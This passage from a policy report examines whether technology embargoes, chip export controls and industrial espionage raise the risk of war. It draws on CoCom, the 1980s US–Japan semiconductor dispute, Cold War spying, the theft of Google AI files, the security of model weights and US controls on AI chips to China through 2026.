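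Their comparison of the two embargoes suggests that China is the harder target in most respects.

| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with the countries imposing controls | At most 10% of their total trade | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Threat to those countries | Direct and shared by most of them | Strong for some, remote for the Netherlands and Germany |
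| Coordination | One committee, with decisions that applied to all at once | Separate talks, which give Chinese companies time to stockpile |
| Ability to use foreign technology | Poor | Good, with strong companies that compete abroad |
| Ability to retaliate | Not a major concern | Large, especially through critical minerals |

Chinese companies can also smuggle chips, rent foreign computers over the internet, and steal designs by hacking. But the United States and its allies still make most of the important technology, as they did in the Cold War.

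The controls may also have an advantage because a frontier AI programme needs very large quantities of advanced chips. The Soviet Union could supply its priority projects with a fairly small number of good computers, so low production mostly hurt civilians. In China, low production could directly hold back the most important projects.

### Whether the embargo made war more likely

There is little sign that the embargo made war more likely. The allies tightened their controls after crises, first when the Korean War began and again when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet Union reacted to the controls by copying, buying and stealing Western technology. The angriest recorded disputes over the embargo were among the allies. The French foreign minister said that the American sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline could mark the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance, and a divided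 alliance might have found it harder to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union also had much less reason than Japan to fight over trade. Soviet industry had never depended on American computers as Japan's navy had on American oil, so the embargo took away little that it already had, and the loss from a cut-off in Copeland's formula was small. CoCom readily granted exceptions during détente, so Soviet leaders had some reason to expect that better relations would bring more trade. China bought advanced American chips freely until recently, so it has lost more than the Soviet Union did, but far less than Japan.

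A single peaceful case can't show that an embargo is safe. Nuclear weapons made war between the superpowers extremely destructive, and probably would have kept the peace with or without CoCom. The Cold War could easily have ended peacefully even if the embargo was harmful. In the earlier bargaining example with a very destructive war, a control did more harm than good if it added about 17 percentage points to the risk of war. If CoCom had added exactly that much over its whole lifetime, and there had been no other cause of war, the odds would still have been almost five to one that the Cold War would end peacefully.

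## The US–Japan semiconductor conflict of the 1980s

While the United States was keeping computers from the Soviet Union, it was losing its lead in memory chips to Japan, one of its closest allies. Many American officials thought this endangered national security. The two countries stayed at peace as the United States responded with an undercover FBI operation, trade cases, tariffs, opposition to a takeover, and public money for research.

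### How Japan took the lead

The dispute was mainly about DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, the chips in which a computer stores data while it works. DRAMs from different makers are nearly interchangeable, and a new generation arrives every few years, so a company that falls behind can lose its sales within months. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes how Japanese companies gained ground in two slumps. American companies were slow to build new plants after the slump of 1974–75, and when demand recovered, Japanese companies filled the shortfall. By 1979 they had 40% of the market for the 16K chip, which holds about 16,000 bits. They kept investing through the next slump, and by the end of 1981 they had 70% of the market for its successor, the 64K chip.

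| World market | Year | American companies | Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1975 | nearly 60% | 20% |
| All chips | 1985 | under 50% | 40% |
| All chips | 1986 (estimate) | under 45% | just over 45% |
| DRAM | 1978 | 70% | under 30% |
| DRAM | 1986 | 20% | 75% |

The figures for all chips come from the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), a report by advisers to the Pentagon. The figures leave out companies that made chips for their own products, of which IBM was by far the largest. With those companies included, the United States still led Japan in 1986, by 50% to 39%.

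Irwin thinks Japanese companies' investment mattered more than the government support that American chipmakers blamed. From 1978 to 1985 Japanese companies spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American companies. Ties to large banks helped the Japanese companies keep spending when they were losing money. The best-known Japanese research programme gave companies $200 million over four years. By 1986 the US government was spending about ten times as much on chip research as the Japanese government, though mostly for defence.

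Prices collapsed in 1985, when computer sales slowed. A 256K chip that had cost $31 in early 1984 cost $3 by the middle of 1985. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs, leaving Texas Instruments and Micron as the only American companies still selling them on the open market. Weak demand contributed more to that year's losses than Japanese competition did. A US government study that Irwin cites attributed three quarters of the fall in American revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share.

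### The security argument

The Defense Science Board reasoned that American forces relied on superior technology to make up for smaller numbers, and that this technology depended on superior chips. Chipmakers could stay ahead only by producing in high volume. That required commercial customers, because the Pentagon bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value. If American companies lost the commercial market, the armed forces would soon depend on foreign suppliers. The board also feared that the Soviet Union could obtain the technology more easily once it moved abroad, a worry that the Toshiba affair soon made more plausible.

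Arguments about AI often make similar predictions, that a commercial lead will become a military one and that losing one part of an industry will lead to losing the rest. An important part of the board's forecast was wrong. The board thought production of microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's calculations, was very likely to follow DRAM production abroad, but Intel prospered by making them.

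The US government never agreed on how serious the danger was. The CIA worried about dependence on foreign chips, but one faction in the Pentagon wanted inexpensive Japanese components and good relations with Japan. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan.

### The theft of IBM's secrets

For most of the 1960s, IBM held about three quarters of the Japanese market for large business computers. By 1970, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, wanted domestic companies that could replace IBM, according to the House of Representatives' *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989), a polemical text in the Congressional Record.

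In autumn 1981 the FBI set up a fake consulting firm in Silicon Valley, Glenmar Associates, that offered computer information. By January, representatives of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric had approached it for data on IBM's newest machines, and IBM provided some confidential documents as bait. The operation ended in June 1982. Time's *Now, from the FBI* reports that agents arrested a Hitachi engineer and two colleagues when they came to collect the documents, and that customs officers took a Mitsubishi engineer off a flight to Tokyo with IBM tapes in his luggage. The FBI accused 17 employees of the two companies, most of them in Japan. Several newspapers reported that the Japanese prime minister had tentatively decided not to extradite them.

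The companies said their employees had believed Glenmar was a legitimate research firm, and Hitachi's lawyers prepared to argue entrapment. But Hitachi later pleaded guilty. Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty* reports that the company had paid $622,000 for the information and that the court fined it $10,000. The American government treated the theft as a crime by two companies rather than a hostile act by Japan.

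### The dumping cases and the 1986 agreement

In June 1985 the American chipmakers' association asked the government to act against barriers in Japan, where American companies had 11% of the market, compared with 83% at home. Ten days later Micron accused Japanese companies of dumping 64K DRAMs, or selling them in the United States below fair value. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed a similar complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data for longer. In December the Commerce Department opened a case on newer DRAMs without waiting for a company to complain. Clyde Prestowitz, the official who proposed this, wanted more bargaining power over Japan.

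The department initially found some prices so low that correcting them would take duties of up to 188%. Irwin doubts that this proves the chips were sold at a loss, because the department compared prices with its own estimate of costs plus a required profit of 8%. The one Japanese company with verifiable figures had earned more than 8% on 64K chips in early 1985. Japan's share of American DRAM purchases had also fallen, from 29% in 1983 to under 14% in 1985.

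The Japanese negotiators faced duties that would take effect automatically if they did not settle. In late June 1986 an American official also told them the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which Irwin thinks was a bluff. The two sides reached an agreement shortly before midnight on 30 July.

Under the agreement, Japanese companies gave the Commerce Department their sales and cost data, and the department set a minimum price for each company's American sales every quarter. The Japanese government also promised to monitor export prices to other countries. In a secret letter, it recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The American government treated this as a promise, but the Japanese government denied having made one, and the Americans could not publish the letter to support their case.

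The price floors caused trouble before the two governments signed the agreement in September. The department had calculated the first floors from old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. Chips remained cheaper in Asia, so traders flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, which could save a buyer tens of thousands of dollars. The European Community complained that the agreement raised prices for its own companies, and in 1988 an international trade panel found that Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries broke trade rules.

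### The 1987 tariffs

By early 1987 American officials believed that Japan was not keeping the agreement. Foreign companies had 8.6% of the Japanese market, almost the same share as before the agreement. To prove that dumping continued in other markets, the CIA secretly lured salesmen from the Japanese company Oki into selling chips in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators.

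On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the Japanese market. These were the first American tariffs since the Second World War to retaliate for Japanese trade practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Remains Adamant on Sanctions*. Japan's exports to the United States must have exceeded the American trade deficit with Japan, which was nearly $60 billion a year, so the tariffs covered at most around half of one percent of those exports.

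Reagan (1987), in *Radio Address to the Nation on Free Trade*, called Japan a good friend and said he did not want a trade war. Within the year, as prices outside Japan rose, he lifted the part of the tariffs imposed over dumping. The rest stayed until 1991, when a new agreement openly stated the 20% figure but said it was not a guarantee. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. Irwin thinks MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and a larger American presence in Japan probably helped. Some MITI officials reportedly welcomed the tariffs because they made Japanese companies more willing to follow the ministry's instructions.

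### Fairchild and Sematech

In October 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu offered about $200 million for 80% of Fairchild, a struggling Californian chipmaker. Fairchild's executives had gone to Japan to find a buyer, and the company already had a foreign owner, the French oil services firm Schlumberger. But defence contracts supplied about 30% of Fairchild's revenue, and the US commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, called the sale a threat to national security.

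The US government never formally blocked Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild. The Los Angeles Times (1987) later reported that Baldrige's side was losing the argument within the administration when he took his objections to reporters on 11 March 1987. Fujitsu withdrew five days later, before any of the agencies reviewing the deal had reached a decision. National Semiconductor then agreed to buy Fairchild for $122 million, about half of what Fujitsu's offer had implied the whole company was worth. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

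The Defense Science Board had also asked for about $200 million a year to support a joint research institute for chip manufacturing. The industry formed Sematech for this purpose, and from 1988 the Defense Department gave it $100 million a year for five years. Sematech worked on production methods that all its members could use. U.S. Memories, a consortium meant to bring American companies back into making DRAMs, collapsed in January 1990 because too few companies would invest or promise to buy its chips.

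### Who gained from the agreement

The agreement was meant to help American chipmakers, but much of the money from higher prices went to their Japanese competitors. MITI could raise export prices only by getting companies to produce and export less, so it ran something close to a cartel. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have fallen. Booming demand for computers was the main cause, but the production cuts contributed. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on the newer 1M DRAM in 1988 alone.

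EPROMs were subject to the same kind of price floors, but their prices did not jump. American companies still made them, and Japan's share of the market was much smaller. This suggests that the floors harmed buyers most where Japanese companies already dominated the market.

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies made about 90% of the memory chips that earned the extra profits. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips for less than their foreign competitors could. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones gained $835 million. By the same estimate, the agreement was responsible for about 2,300 American chip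 jobs, each of which cost buyers more than $500,000.

In the United States, Texas Instruments and Micron gained most. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. High prices also helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai enter the market, since the agreement did not restrict South Korean companies. American pressure thus weakened Japanese chipmakers partly by helping South Korean ones, and within a few years Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker.

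The agreement probably explains little of the American recovery. It set price floors for only two kinds of memory chip, and the companies that had abandoned DRAMs did not resume making them. The market for microprocessors and similar chips grew by over 20% a year from 1988 to 1992, while growth in memory slowed to about 7%. Microprocessors were also more profitable, because competitors could not easily make identical ones. Irwin argues that Japanese competition in DRAMs pushed American companies into this better business.

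Irwin was not a complete outsider, since he worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986–87, when its economists were sceptical of the industry's case. The agreement did more for American sales in Japan than for the industry as a whole. Irwin finds little support for the idea that better microprocessors caused the rise in the foreign share of the Japanese market, so MITI's pressure deserves more of the credit. American chipmakers' share of the world market had already stopped falling in the mid-1980s, before Sematech received any public money, so Sematech did not stop the decline, though it may have helped later.

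### Why an ally is a weak test

The dispute combined espionage, threats and coercion, but there was no realistic prospect of war. Japan relied on American forces for its defence and had no military aim against the United States. In the bargaining model, the leading state attacks because its chances of winning a war against its rival are about to fall. Japanese success in memory chips hardly changed the United States' chances of winning a war against Japan. The Defense Science Board worried that the United States might run short of chips in a war with another country. The United States therefore had no motive for preventive attack that the tariffs and price floors could have removed.

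The case is evidence against the simple idea that coercion makes people angry enough to fight, though the coercion was mild. Japan could still sell almost everything it made to the United States, and Reagan had said what Japan must do for him to lift the tariffs. In Copeland's terms, Japanese leaders had good reason to expect trade to continue.

The alliance also restrained the American side. During talks in 1982, the State Department and the National Security Council would not let negotiators even hint at retaliation, for fear of harming relations with Japan. American companies with business ties to Japan were also less eager to confront it. The economist Andrew Dick, in a comment published with Irwin's study, counts 52 research, technology and production agreements between American chipmakers and their Japanese competitors in the years before the 1986 agreement.

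The tools were different too. The United States wanted Japanese companies to charge more for their chips and buy more American ones. Apart from opposing Fujitsu's purchase of Fairchild, it was not trying to keep technology from Japan, so the case is little evidence of how a country reacts when a rival refuses to sell to it.

A rival would also find Japan's concessions hard to accept. Japanese companies handed detailed cost data to a foreign government, and their own government steered their purchases towards foreign suppliers. Beijing might well regard a similar demand for data from its chipmakers as espionage. The other country that offered such terms, South Korea, was also an ally under American protection. It made the offer in January 1993, when its companies faced American dumping duties, but Washington let it drop because Micron preferred the duties. By the end of that year, American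 officials were complaining that the foreign share of Japan's chip market had slipped below 20%, and a MITI official said that the pressure was convincing the ministry never to negotiate such an agreement again.

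## Espionage between rivals that did not go to war

Japan agreed to give the United States cost data from its chipmakers, but a government that wants an enemy's secrets usually has to steal them. The great powers have spied on each other constantly since the Second World War and have never gone to war over it.

### Why governments put up with spying

Nearly every government spies, so few want a rule against it. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the personnel records of about 22 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same.

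No treaty forbids peacetime espionage as such. A spy normally breaks the law of the country he spies on, and sending agents there may violate its sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about how far hacking from abroad violates sovereignty too. Stealing information is not an armed attack, so it gives the victim no right to respond with force.

Spying is easy to deny, which helps both sides. The accused government can call the charge false, and the victim can keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, spying will be even less risky for the country that does it, but the victim may also be more likely to blame the wrong country.

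Spying can also calm fears. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 US intelligence had concluded, with the help of satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers. But when the US government publicly expressed its new confidence, Soviet leaders realised their weakness was no longer secret, which was probably one reason they sent missiles to Cuba the next year. In a 1972 treaty the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other.

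Espionage can be dangerous when it goes undetected. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

### The usual replies

A government can expel a diplomat without giving a reason. Britain expelled or barred 105 Soviet officials in 1971. In 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, citing the theft of research, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu. Governments also run counter-operations, such as the fake consulting firm the FBI used to trap Hitachi.

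Hackers who stay in their own country rarely face trial, so an indictment mainly serves to publish the evidence against them. The United States often adds sanctions. The Frontier Post's *Treasury Sanctions China-Linked Hackers for Targeting U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes the response to a Chinese group that had targeted American officials and defence companies. In March 2024 the US government indicted seven people, sanctioned two of them and a front company of China's Ministry of State Security, and offered a reward for information. Britain imposed matching sanctions. In January 2025, Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China* reports, the United States sanctioned a hacker it linked to a break-in at the Treasury and offered up to $10 million for information about state-backed hackers.

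These replies hurt individuals and companies much more than the government behind the spying. Even spying that causes a political disaster may not change relations much. In April 1974 West Germany arrested Günter Guillaume, an aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt, as an East German spy, and Brandt resigned within two weeks. Between the arrest and the resignation, the two German states opened permanent missions in each other's capitals, as planned. Such mild replies help keep the peace, but they give a government little reason to stop spying.

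### The theft of the atomic bomb

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Even with it, they had to find uranium and build reactors, which took an enormous industrial effort.

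Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The United States executed two members of another spy ring, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, in 1953. It did not attack the Soviet Union, though some officials wanted to. In an August 1950 speech, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. The government had rejected preventive war in a policy paper that April. Truman instead approved work on the hydrogen bomb and a much larger arsenal.

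The theft therefore sped up an arms race but did not lead to war. It may even have reduced the danger of war by shortening the American monopoly, when a preventive attack would have been least risky for the United States. But the United States did not attack during the four years of its monopoly, so another two or three years might also have passed peacefully.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

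The United States has long distinguished between spying for national security, which it accepts, and stealing secrets to help companies, which it says it does not do. For many years, China did not publicly accept this distinction. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for such theft, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that he was about to use it against Chinese companies.

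On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' competitive advantage. The promise was not legally binding and did not cover ordinary espionage.

Chinese hacking of companies did decline. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in 2014, a year before the promise. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some groups may also have become harder to detect.

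The improvement did not last. In November 2018, amid a trade war, a senior National Security Agency official said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, the United States indicted two hackers it linked to the Ministry of State Security for stealing from technology companies. At best, the threat of sanctions and the promise together reduced one kind of spying for two or three years. The promise would also work poorly for AI, because a government that stole model weights could say it wanted them for national security.

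### What East Germany gained

Few thefts of information leave enough records to measure their value. East German industrial espionage is an exception, because the files of the country's foreign intelligence service recorded what informants sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) matched the reports that informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 to different industries. They then tested whether industries that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

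ITIF, a Washington think tank, reported in 2022 that one standard deviation more information from spying narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

East Germany was still far behind. ITIF (2020) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which found a smaller effect from spying. In that version, West German productivity was 3.6 times East German productivity. Without spying, East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower, making the West about four times as productive. The same version put the value of the espionage at €5.8 billion and its cost at €11 million, a return of more than 500 to one. A cost that low probably leaves out much of the expense of running informants for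 twenty years.

The main difficulty is that states don't choose their spies' targets at random. If East Germany sent spies after secrets for industries it was already planning to improve, some of the progress would have happened anyway. In an earlier version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson checked their result against several other measures of technology transfer and it held up, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

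Most of East Germany's gain from espionage came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and the gain was largest in industries already close to the West German level. Both findings suggest that China could gain more from stealing AI secrets than East Germany gained on average, because Chinese developers are close to the frontier and a set of model weights is among the most valuable single pieces of information a spy could steal.

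### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved computing infrastructure rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding negotiated for a senior post at one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his identification card to make it seem he was at the office. A Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* said the company had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate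 and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. The evidence suggested at most that Ding's intentions had changed in late 2023, months after he copied the files. The Justice Department is appealing.

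On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, and that Ding must also pay more than $189,000.

The case then became a diplomatic dispute. On 19 October the State Department used a 2022 law on the theft of trade secrets to sanction Zhisuan, the venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that the government first used this law in February, against a Russian broker of hacking tools. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)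 reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

So far the courts have found a theft by an ambitious employee, not an operation by the Chinese state. Another engineer, Xiaolang Zhang, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing files on Apple's self-driving car before leaving for a Chinese company, and also received a short prison sentence. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI. The company thought the intruder had no link to a foreign government and did not tell the FBI. These cases are weak evidence of how much China steals, because a successful state operation might never be discovered.

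### What a thief could do with the weights

A thief with the weights of a frontier model would save the cost of development and could avoid the developer's safety restrictions on the public version, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of a Financial Times report. The thief could also adapt the model to other uses and study it for weaknesses that might affect the original.

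But running a model takes chips, and doing more work with it takes more of them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could give him only 16,000, or 8% of that. Transformer also says that OpenAI planned to run its automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. If DeepSeek had the assistant's weights and used all its chips to run it, it could do about an eighth as much work with it as OpenAI, and would have no chips left for its customers or its own research.

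Stealing a model's weights also doesn't give the thief the knowledge to make the next one. The thief would still need engineers who understood the training methods, and software to make thousands of chips work together. Ding took information about such software. Without these engineers and software, the stolen model would fall behind as the leader built better ones.

Suppose a follower trails the leader by ten months and steals the leader's newest model once a year. Its lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, then grows by a month every month until it reaches ten months, when the follower's own research has caught up with the stolen model. The lag averages just under six months over the year, so a yearly theft would remove about 40% of the lag in model quality. The follower would still have far fewer chips to run the model on.

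### How well the laboratories protect them

RAND has proposed five security levels for model weights. A laboratory at the third level should be able to stop criminal groups, but only one at the fifth could expect to resist the most determined efforts of the most capable states. Newsit reports that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI and Anthropic are at the third level or slightly below it. If they are right, China could probably steal the weights by making the theft a high priority. The claim rests on unnamed sources rather than a published audit, but Anthropic admits it needs to invest more in defending against state attackers. OpenAI says protecting its models is a high priority and that it has several layers of defence.

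Better protection would require tighter limits on who can handle sensitive research, which could slow a laboratory while its competitors keep their pace. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme measures, such as close surveillance of staff, might keep talented people from joining. A company bears these drawbacks itself, while much of the damage from a theft falls on its country, so the company may spend less on security than its government would like.

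### Whether secure weights make an attack more likely

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma: a lead that a rival can steal does not last, but a lead that it cannot steal gives the rival more reason to attack. They consider three ways out and find none satisfactory. The rival might not have noticed how important the technology is, but then the leader would have no one to race against. The leader might hide its progress, but data centres and their electricity use are hard to conceal. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but it would believe this only if the race were so close that nobody had time to be careful. They say less about a fourth possibility, that the rival thinks even a limited attack would be too damaging to itself.

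In the earlier example of a fast follower, an American breakthrough would cut the follower's chance of winning a war from 40% to 10%, but successful copying would keep it at 30%. Trying to copy takes 3 points off the follower's payoff whether or not it works. If theft succeeds with probability *s*, waiting is therefore worth 7 + 20*s*, and attacking is worth 40 minus the losses from the attack.

| Cost of attacking | Chance of theft above which the follower waits |
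|---|---|
| 15 | 90% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 30 or more | None needed |

If attacking would lower the follower's payoff by 25, the leader could reduce the chance of theft from 90% to 45% and the follower would still wait, but a further reduction to 35% would make it attack. If attacking would lower the follower's payoff by more than 30, even perfect security would not provoke an attack. The dilemma, like the earlier case for chip controls, therefore applies mainly to attacks that a government expects to keep small.

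In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney offers a rough personal estimate of about 70% for the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay the American programme by at least six months, through anything from cyberattacks to bombing. The chance of both is therefore about 42%. Delaney also thinks theft could encourage restraint, because a follower that can keep stealing model weights may never fall far enough behind to need to attack.

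A chip shortage weakens that restraint. Suppose a follower has so few chips that stolen weights could keep its odds at only 20%. If an attack costs 25, the follower would wait only if theft had at least an 80% chance of success, instead of 40%. The leader's chip controls can therefore make its rival more likely to attack even if the leader's security stays the same.

History is little help with the second half of the dilemma, because the Soviet Union and East Germany both had successful spies. Their restraint can't show what a state would do if it had no hope of stealing what it needed. The atomic case is evidence against the idea that a lead is worthless if a rival steals the technology. The United States kept its monopoly for four years despite Fuchs's spying, although it did not know how soon the monopoly would end.

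Poor security also has dangers. Criminals as well as China might steal the weights. A leader that expected to lose its advantage within months might rush to use it, whereas a more secure lead would let it slow down for safety work. If the leader discovered a theft in time, it might attack to preserve its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more likely kind of preventive attack.

Delaney mentions an unusual option for people who would rather have the two countries restrain each other through the threat of sabotage than have the United States race ahead. American laboratories could deliberately stop short of the highest security level. China would then see more of their work and could interfere by hacking, so it would have less reason to bomb anything. But weaker security would also help every other capable intruder, and a government would find it hard to defend publicly after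 a theft.

A less drastic approach would be to secure the model weights but let the rival see enough to judge how far the programme had advanced. Katzke and Futerman think satellites could detect the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need without exposing other secrets. If the two countries had agreed on a limit, this would help them check that both were keeping it. Without an agreement, the monitoring might only show the trailing country that its rival was about to gain an advantage it could neither copy nor match.

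## Measured effects of US controls on AI chips

A country that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips from China. These controls are the most important attempt so far to hold back a rival in AI without force. Researchers can measure their effects in several ways, but smugglers and their customers hide some of the most important data.

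### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, above the main limit of 4,800.

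A fixed limit lets a company design a chip that falls just below it. The first rule covered a chip only if it also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links and left their arithmetic power almost unchanged. BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic power but so much memory bandwidth that it may be better than the H100 at running finished models. By the April 2026 estimates in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, chips that Nvidia and AMD had tailored to the rules made up about 86% of the foreign AI compute China had bought legally.

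Nvidia relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make its chips outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Every leading chip plant uses some of these, so the US government can forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip covered by the rule stays controlled even after someone builds it into a server abroad.

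Other controls limit what China can make for itself. Since December 2024, the United States has restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chipmakers also need lithography machines to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind, and it has never shipped one to China, though it still sells less advanced machines there.

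### From the first rule to late 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sorts all countries into tiers; the Trump administration says in May that it will not enforce it |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 |
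| July–August 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again, and Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales |
| September 2025 | BIS extends controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspends the rule in November |
| December 2025 | President Trump approves sales of the much stronger H200, with 25% for the government |
| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing H200 licences case by case instead of presuming denial |
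| August 2026 | The first H200s reach mainland China under the new policy |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad; Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

The H200 licences capped total shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users and required buyers to keep others from using the chips remotely, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute describes the change as a move from strict exclusion to managed access. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected its 25% there as an import tariff. They may have been routed this way because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

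Few of these chips arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. By the time ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, Beijing had imposed its own limits. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) states that each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

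By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, enough to buy about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Either Nvidia sold most of the waiting chips at another time or the 600,000 figure is too high. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China but did not say why.

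### What the controls are for

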